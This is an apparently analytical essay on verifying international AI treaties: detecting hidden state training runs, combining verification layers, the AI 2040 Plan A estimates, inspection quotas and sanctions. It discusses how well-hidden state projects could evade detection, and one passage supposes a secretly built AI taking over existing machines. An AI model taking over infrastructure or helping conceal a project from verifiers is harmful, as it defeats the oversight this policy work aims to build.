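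A company with 100,000 employees could not send everyone to be interviewed, so the verifier would have to choose a sample. If 20 of 1,000 AI staff know about a hidden run and the verifier interviews 100 of the 1,000 at random, the chance of interviewing at least one of the 20 is about 88 percent. But if each informed person interviewed has only a 10 percent chance of revealing anything, by choice or by mistake, the chance that the interviews expose the run falls to about 18 percent. Four such rounds in a year would raise it to about 55 percent, if the rounds were independent. Lie detectors would add little, because scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening.

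An informant also needs a safe place to go. Scher suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families, because a state can punish relatives who stay behind. Beri and Baker propose witness protection and the American S visa, which is for foreigners who help with criminal investigations. These offers work best for people who can travel, but a state with a secret project would probably restrict its researchers' travel.

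If a state refused interviews, the verifier would depend on spies, intercepted messages and hacked computers. The draft treaty on superintelligence expects its members to collect such intelligence for their own security and pass it on, but does not oblige them to. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. These agencies may hold back what they know to protect their sources, and other countries may doubt what they do share, especially after the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons.

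## How large a covert project could grow before it is found

A verifier who misses a covert project with one method may still catch it with another, so the operator has to evade every method for as long as the project runs. How large the project can grow depends on how well the methods combine and how soon the hidden chips produce something dangerous.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues sort the stronger methods into six layers. They think each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance by itself.

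| Layer | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips that log their own activity | Unsolved technical problems; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar, checked against reruns of declared work | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers |
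| Whistleblower programs | Staff who come forward | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty |
| Interviews | Staff who give something away | Depends on how well they lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Hard for other countries to check |

Baker and colleagues use satellite images and public records only as supplements in this scheme, because they consider them less robust. The three layers that rely on people need little preparation. The technical layers will probably remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic about data centers, finding that countries could verify rules on them within a few years with a serious effort. One scheme would need purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data center that both sides had verified.

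If the layers were independent and had chances p1, p2 and so on of finding a project, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − p6).

If six layers were independent and each had a 30 percent chance of detecting a project, together they would find 88 percent of projects. Baker and colleagues call their layers "largely independent", which is fair as far as the evidence goes, since a power meter and a whistleblower have little in common. But the layers share some weaknesses. Network taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyze their data, so tampering with those computers could defeat both. Neither can monitor a chip that inspectors have not found. Whistleblower programs and interviews rely on the same employees, so a state that silences those employees defeats both.

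The following invented figures show how much this could matter.

| Assumption | Chance that at least one layer finds the project |
|---|---|
| Six independent layers, 30% each | 88% |
| Inspectors don't know the chips exist, so only the three layers that rely on people work, 30% each | 66% |
| Half of projects have poor security (55% per layer), half excellent (5% per layer) | 63% |
| Only projects with excellent security go ahead | 26% |

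A verifier should plan for something close to the last row. A government can judge its own security before it decides to cheat, so the projects that go ahead will tend to be well hidden.

### Detection over time

A project that survives its first year still has to survive the next. If a verifier discovers projects at a constant yearly rate r, the chance of having found a given project after t years is

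1 − e^(−r × t).

The rates of independent layers add, so six layers at 5 percent a year each would give a combined rate of 30 percent a year. The rates in this table are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

| Yearly rate of discovery | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for every project | 26% | 59% | 78% | 95% |
| 55% for half of projects, 5% for the rest | 24% | 47% | 58% | 69% |
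| 9% for every project | 9% | 24% | 37% | 60% |

The first two rows have the same average rate. In the second row, the verifier finds most of the careless projects early and then finds the careful ones slowly. The 9 percent rate would produce a median delay of seven and a half years, the same as in the six secret weapons programs described earlier.

The rate would also change during a project's life. Buying chips and building the site involve the most outsiders, so a project that gets through those stages may be less likely to be found afterwards, at least until its chips wear out and it has to buy more.

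### The AI Futures Project's estimate

The fullest published estimate of what a state could hide comes from a supplement to AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published on July 9, 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the scenario as a call to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee whose team wrote Plan A, calls it a proposal and not a prediction, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). This affects how to read the estimate, because in the scenario, the American government makes good decisions throughout.

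Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, describes its search for AI chips in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would send auditors to the few factories that make the chips, so that new ones went only to licensed customers. They would find most existing chips in data centers too large to hide and trace the rest through sales records. They would then move nearly all existing chips to sites that both countries could inspect. Alexander reports Plan A's estimate that the search could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips.

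The supplement estimates that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. The estimate assumes that China starts a year before the deal and runs the diversion competently, and that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. This is an 80 percent range, so there is a real chance of a larger diversion. It covers only what China could take without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation", so American agencies might strongly suspect a project well inside the range.

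Alexander's missing 1.5 percent is close to the top of that range. He also writes that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips would be at inspected sites, which is a much stronger claim than saying the same of the world's chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents and cites a world total of 20 million, which puts China's share at 14 percent. If that share were the same when the deal began, 1.4 percent of the world's compute would be a tenth of China's.

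The scenario and the supplement give different sizes for the hidden project. In the scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, which one author compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. The supplement's median is 1.5 million. These are 0.25 and 0.75 percent of the world total, so both fall within the range. A reply to the reader who quoted the median describes it as "before accounting for detection". Most likely, 1.5 million is what China could typically divert, with no allowance for the chance that someone later finds the site, and the branch follows a single project with a third as many chips.

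The figure of 200 million is consistent with current growth. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grew as fast, the 15 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 would become about 230 million by the start of 2029. The hidden quantities are realistic too, since smugglers had already moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate.

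A fraction of one percent would still be a lot of computing power. At 40 percent utilization, 500,000 H100s could perform 1.7×10^27 operations in 100 days, more than three times the total for Grok 4, the largest publicly known run. Even 200,000, the bottom of the range, could exceed Grok 4's total in that time. The estimate is reassuring only if the AI that the verifier fears would take far more compute to train than today's largest models.

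Such a project would also be a large industrial site. Running 500,000 H100-equivalents would take about 430 MW with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2. The covert project in Plan A sits under a hydroelectric dam, which could provide cooling water, as well as power without a new grid connection.

### How long the hidden chips would take

Alexander reports that the authors calculated a hidden project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. One reader worked out that the covert branch of the scenario implied superintelligence in about 2044. Without a deal, an open race reaches it in 2031, a year after the pause would take full effect. The reader asked why the covert project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially when Plan A would make almost everyone else's research public.

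The author who replied argued that computing power is a key driver of progress. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research and development, 200 times as many as the hidden project had. The authors' best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes the intelligence explosion 6 times slower, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, the time needed would be roughly

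years in an open race × 6^(log₁₀ of the compute ratio).

The table uses this formula to estimate how long a hidden project would take to do one year's work. The formula applies the paper's rule to cuts much larger than the tenfold cut the paper describes, and it ignores any help from published research.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Years to match one year's work on 100 million | Years to match one year's work on 20 million |
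|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 126 | 36 |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 62 | 18 |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 26 | 7.5 |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 16 | 4.6 |

Comparing the hidden project with 100 million chips treats the whole world's research as a single effort. In an open race the leading company would have only part of that compute, and the last column assumes it had a fifth. On that assumption, a project with 500,000 hidden chips would need 18 years, not far from the 14 that the branch implies. A project at the supplement's median of 1.5 million chips would need seven and a half years, and one at the top of its range would need less than five. The claim of more than a decade therefore seems to depend on the project being smaller than the supplement's median. These times also depend on the slowdown rule. If a tenfold cut in compute slowed progress by a factor of 3.5, the median project would need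 about four years, and with a factor of 8 it would need about ten.

A verifier might still have enough time to find a covert project. The chance of finding one within seven and a half years is 89 percent if the yearly rate of discovery is 30 percent, but only about 50 percent if the rate is 9 percent.

Worn-out chips would slow the project further. A reader who was less worried about covert projects suggested that most chips break after about five years. If half failed every five years, 500,000 chips would shrink to 125,000 after ten years. Replacements would be hard to get because auditors would be watching the factories.

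Theft would have the opposite effect. A project that stole the weights of a finished model could skip the computation that produced them. It could also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. In the scenario, the participating countries are confident by January 2030 that they can prevent theft. *Suggestions For Further Work* argues that they could stay paused for longer if they lacked that confidence, though they would eventually have to agree on the matter. It lists better limits on distillation as an open research problem.

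### When algorithms improve

Alexander warns that better chips and algorithms also limit how long such a deal can last. Once academic hardware can train a dangerous AI, he argues, anybody could hide a few scattered machines, and rivals could no longer make an agreement without trusting each other.

The earlier example of an outdated legal threshold assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, but the true rate is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. The ends of that range correspond to yearly reductions by factors of 5.3 and 1.8. The table shows how many H100s a hidden operator would need to reproduce, in 100 days, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

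| Yearly gain | Today | In two years | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 29,000 | 8,800 | 1,500 |
| 3-fold | 29,000 | 3,200 | 120 |
| 5.3-fold | 29,000 | 1,000 | 7 |

A cluster of 3,200 H100s needs only about 4 MW, too little for satellites to detect reliably. A cluster of 120 chips would fit in 15 ordinary servers, few enough for a university department. Within a few years, a verifier that depends on finding large sites would therefore be unable to detect training runs that reach any fixed level of ability, unless efficiency gains were near the bottom of the range. The five-year figures are speculative because past gains may not continue and may not apply equally to small runs.

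A hidden project benefits only from the progress that reaches it. Suppose it has a 200-fold shortage of research compute, as in the authors' comparison, and that the compute needed for a dangerous result falls as algorithms improve. If the project relied entirely on leaked methods, it would make up the shortage in

ln(200) ÷ (share that leaks × ln(yearly gain)) years.

| Yearly gain | Everything leaks | Half leaks | A quarter leaks |
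|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 9 years | 18 years | 36 years |
| 3-fold | 5 years | 10 years | 19 years |
| 5.3-fold | 3 years | 6 years | 13 years |

If the full threefold yearly gain leaked to the project, a verifier with a 30 percent yearly discovery rate would have a 76 percent chance of finding it in time. If only half leaked, which here means the project would improve about 1.7-fold a year, the chance would be 94 percent. Keeping methods from spreading can therefore help as much as better detection.

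Plan A appears to do the reverse, since it would publish nearly all AI research. Plan A responds that it would restrict algorithmic progress heavily and let AI improve mainly through more computing power, which a hidden project cannot copy. It would also steer companies towards improvements that spread less easily, such as huge libraries of training tasks, methods designed around particular hardware, and algorithms that work well only at large scale. New architectures and better ways of adjusting weights would still spread quickly.

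How much would leak under such rules is largely guesswork. One reader claimed that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If only the remaining tenth helped a hidden project, it would need 48 years to make up the 200-fold shortage, assuming an overall gain of threefold a year. But a project with 1.5 million H100-equivalents would be large by today's standards, so some of the methods that depend on scale would help it too. *Suggestions For Further Work* calls for research into how software progress happens, and says that if restricting algorithms proves impractical, governments may have to limit total computing power instead.

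*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an episode from Plan A's own scenario in which researchers look for ways to make AI learn on the job from relatively little data. Because research is public, companies and nonprofits all over the world quickly notice a breakthrough. The scenario calls it "a huge gift" to any covert projects that exist. Public discussion gives governments a chance to ban the method, but a hidden project could ignore the ban.

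### Objections to the plan

Some critics would restrict what AI researchers can publish. One suggested limiting access to advanced methods to people with security clearance, and placing Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Someone else replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it without the other knowing. Such secrecy would keep the method from private groups but not from the two states most able to hide a large project. The public would also find it harder to judge whether a new model was safe.

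Other critics object to the amount of computing power that Plan A would allow. Tom Davidson called it "dry tinder", because countries could quickly turn it to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. A version that limited computing power instead of algorithms would avoid this, and *Suggestions For Further Work* accepts that it would be easier to enforce. But hidden chips matter more when the legal stock is smaller. A secret project with 100,000 chips would have 0.05 percent of a world total of 200 million. If countries had dismantled most of their AI chips and the factories that made them, the same project might have more computing power than anyone else.

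A critic who favored dismantling chip production thought this risk was small. He expected espionage to uncover such a project more than 70 percent of the time, and doubted that governments afraid enough of AI to destroy their own factories would start one. He added that a secretly built AI would still need robots and industry to threaten anyone, and that outsiders would notice these in a world that had few. Under Plan A, such an AI could try to take over existing machines. The reply was that either country could gain power by secretly building a more capable AI than the other, so fear alone would not remove the temptation.

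*Suggestions For Further Work* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. In the scenario, the danger has passed by 2040 because better lie detectors and confidential auditing by AI have made the participating countries very confident that no hidden project exists.

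## From suspicion to inspection and penalty

Most of a verifier's suspicions will be wrong, because covert training sites are rare and ordinary buildings that resemble them are common. Before a government can punish anyone, it has to rule out false alarms and usually get inspectors inside the suspected site. Arms control has a long and often discouraging record of attempts to do this.

### Why most alarms are false

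Suppose a verifier has a list of 1,000 candidate sites, two of them covert. A method based on heat and power use flags 90 percent of covert sites and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. On average it will flag 1.8 covert sites and 49.9 innocent ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 49.9) ≈ 3.5%.

The method is still useful because a site it does not flag has only about a one in 4,700 chance of being covert. The verifier can set aside almost 950 sites and give the rest a second test. The table assumes that each further test is as accurate as the first and that errors are independent across tests.

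| Tests that flagged the site | Covert sites left, on average | Innocent sites left | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% |
| Two | 1.6 | 2.5 | 39% |
| Three | 1.5 | 0.1 | 92% |

Every added test also gives a covert site another chance to escape. A covert site has a 27 percent chance of passing at least one of the three.

A second test adds much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Thermal images and electricity bills, for example, would probably both wrongly flag an ordinary data center. If the second test flagged half of the innocent sites that the first had flagged, about 25 would remain, and only 6 percent of alarms would be real. A verifier should therefore follow up a thermal image with a different kind of evidence, such as chip sales records or a tip from an employee.

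### How many inspections are enough

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for technical checks that are not ready yet. Inspectors at a suspected site could count the chips, compare their serial numbers with a registry and install cameras. But governments limit this kind of access. In 1963, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether to allow seven inspections a year or three.

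Inspections mattered in that dispute because governments could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake using seismometers. According to War on the Rocks, each number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government would accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

The next table applies different quotas to the 1,000 sites. It assumes that inspectors choose at random among the flagged sites and always recognize a covert run once they are inside.

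| Inspections a year | Chance of finding a given covert site after one test | After two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 60% |
| 7 | 12% | 80% |
| 20 | 35% | 81% |

Three inspections guided by good evidence achieve more than 20 guided by poor evidence. States that cannot agree on a large inspection quota could therefore gain a lot by improving the tests used to choose where inspectors go.

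### Special and challenge inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency can demand a special inspection when a state's declarations and the agency's routine visits leave serious doubts. It has rarely done so. Romania invited one in 1992, after its communist government had fallen. The real test came in North Korea, where the agency's samples suggested in 1992 that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and American satellite images showed two suspected waste sites. The agency's board demanded access in February 1993. North Korea refused, and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision, but left in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

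The agency did not demand a special inspection in Syria after Israel bombed the suspected reactor there. Syria allowed one visit to the site, in June 2008, and refused later requests. The agency concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a stronger right, which is to request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and can then keep them away from the site for up to 108 hours. The state may also cover sensitive equipment or limit how many rooms the inspectors can enter, though they choose which ones. The 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, and neither the accuser nor the accused can take part.

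No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection. A state that accuses another and finds nothing looks foolish, may reveal how it got its information, and invites an inspection of its own sites in return. States have been much more willing to use inspections that require no accusation. The START I treaty of 1991 led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and its successor New START allowed each side up to 18 a year. An AI agreement could likewise give each side a yearly quota of visits that it need not justify. However, START inspectors mostly visited declared bases, and an AI verifier would need to visit undeclared sites as well.

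### Access and espionage

States fear inspections partly because of what inspectors may learn. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, cited in War on the Rocks, argue that arms control is rare because the access one state needs to check another's compliance can also expose weaknesses to exploit in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missiles in silos, which are easy to identify from outside, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons and sit in factories full of unrelated trade secrets. AI falls between the two because a large cluster is a visible industrial installation but may serve customers, intelligence analysts and the military at once.

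The essay's central claim is that an improvement in one part of AI verification can worsen another. For example, a company might report only its total chip use to protect its secrets. The totals leave doubts, so the verifier asks for them more often. The more frequent totals then reveal how the company schedules its experiments and how reliable its equipment is. Better AI analysis would extract still more from the same figures, including those the verifier stored years earlier. The company then asks to report less, while domestic opponents of the agreement use the remaining uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks.

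The essay's answer is "filterability", which means the inspected party can confirm for itself what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. The essay describes the feasibility of this as conjecture when the adversary is a state. The gateway device proposed by Cankaya and colleagues is a step toward filterability, because the company gets an identical copy of everything the device sends the verifier.

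Improvements can also reinforce one another, which the essay's argument underrates. In the example above, if inspectors visited every site flagged by a single test, they would enter about 28 innocent sites for each covert one. If they visited only sites flagged by two independent tests, they would enter about 1.5. Gathering better evidence before inspections therefore protects honest companies' secrets as well as catching more violators.

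### Penalties for companies and measures against states

A regulator can match its response to the strength of the evidence. One flagged test justifies a letter asking the company what the site is for, and two might justify an order to produce power bills and chip records. American judges can issue a search warrant without finding that guilt is more likely than not, but they need a suspected crime. The state AI laws impose only civil fines, so investigators seeking a warrant would probably have to suspect another offense, such as fraud or smuggling. Violating export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, which may deter an executive who would accept a fine on the company.

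Courts and regulators can also take away what a violator gained. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete face recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. A similar order could cover a secretly trained model, but nobody could be sure the company had not kept a copy. Confiscating the hardware would be easier to confirm and would be a far heavier penalty than the state fines.

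Foreign courts cannot seize a government's chips, but other states can cut off exports, freeze assets or go to the UN Security Council, where China and the United States can each veto a resolution. The American strategist Fred Iklé argued in 1961 that detection deters little unless the violator fears what will follow it. In 1983, for instance, American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where a missile defense treaty prohibited it. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking satellites and admitted the violation only in 1989. A 100-day training run would end long before such a dispute was settled.

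When the violator is a private company, the state where it operates can limit the damage by prosecuting the company and letting foreign inspectors check that the run has stopped. If the state refuses, other governments have reason to treat the run as the state's own.

### The draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, sets out the most detailed response to a finding of a violation. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the European threshold and less than the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. Further training of existing models could not exceed 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

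Owners would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a monitored facility. The draft now also counts a cluster's memory, as Rahman recommended. Registration makes a violation much easier to prove, because an operator who learns inspectors are coming can erase a model in minutes but cannot easily remove thousands of unregistered chips. The draft presumes that anyone who trains above the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

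Very small sites remain a problem. Rahman estimates that two clusters of exactly 16 H100s each, costing $1.6 million in total, could together exceed 10^24 FLOP within two years. Neither would have to register, and inspectors who found one might be unable to prove that it was part of a larger run.

| Response in the draft | Who can start it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | Any member | Reply within 36 hours, explanation within 5 days |
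| Challenge inspection | The United States and China, by consensus | Access within 24 hours; at most 20 a year in one country |
| More monitoring, surrender of chips, or a call for sanctions | The United States and China, by consensus | Only after they find a violation |
| Sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes | Any member with credible evidence | Last resort; must be proportionate and stop when the threat ends |

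Each country would also have to set domestic penalties severe enough to deter its own researchers from forbidden work.

The consensus rule is a serious weakness because either of the two countries most able to hide a large run could veto an inspection of its own territory, and then a finding against itself. Excluding the accused from the vote, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, would leave the accuser to decide alone, because the council would start with only two members. An automatic quota of inspections would avoid this. Under the draft as written, a country that suspects China or the United States has few collective options between asking a question and using force.

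The provision for force is also legally doubtful. The draft treats preventive strikes as self-defense under the UN Charter, which recognizes that right "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is hard to describe as an armed attack. Members would promise not to retaliate against justified strikes, but countries outside the agreement would have made no such promise. The draft cites the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as precedents.

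Scher and his co-authors concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They also concede that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian governments. They prefer these drawbacks to a race that might kill everyone, so a reader who thinks that outcome very unlikely will find the drawbacks too great. Some people who share their fear think the draft is too lenient because it leaves the chips in existence. A country that expelled the inspectors could quickly start a forbidden run. If governments had dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

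### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rival powers can already restrain one another without a treaty. If one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and fear of this should discourage the attempt. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from secretly degrading a training run to bombing a data center. To keep the arrangement stable, the paper recommends that states communicate clearly how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and allow some transparency into them.

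*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to disrupt it. A covert run removes the first condition, and nobody can sabotage a site they have not found. The threat of sabotage might also encourage concealment, because a government that expects attacks on its visible data centers has a reason to hide the next one.

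*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides but warns that sabotage could escalate into war. If AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which the paper considers dangerously unstable. Covert sabotage may also not deter a government, because large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons. If the government doesn't realize that a rival caused the failure, it has no reason to stop trying.

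False alarms make attacks especially hard to justify. In the example above, a state that attacked every site flagged by two independent tests would hit more innocent sites than covert ones. Even if it required three tests to flag a site, about one target in thirteen would be innocent. Inspecting the wrong building causes some embarrassment and perhaps exposes a few secrets, while a missile strike could kill people and start a war.

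### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the Americans say "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese say "AI". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify, or what each side would share.

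The dialogue has produced nothing public on verification, such as a commitment by either country to declare training runs, count chips or admit inspectors. In a speech before the leaders met again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports. At the meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, the leaders promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

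VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes experts who expected little more than a system for the US and China to notify each other of incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He added that China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on.

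An incident channel could eventually carry questions about suspicious sites too. From 1972, American and Soviet officials used a standing commission to raise doubts about arms control compliance in private, so each side could explain itself before the other accused it in public. The AI channel could work the same way if both governments agreed to answer such questions, but so far they have described it only as a way to communicate about incidents.
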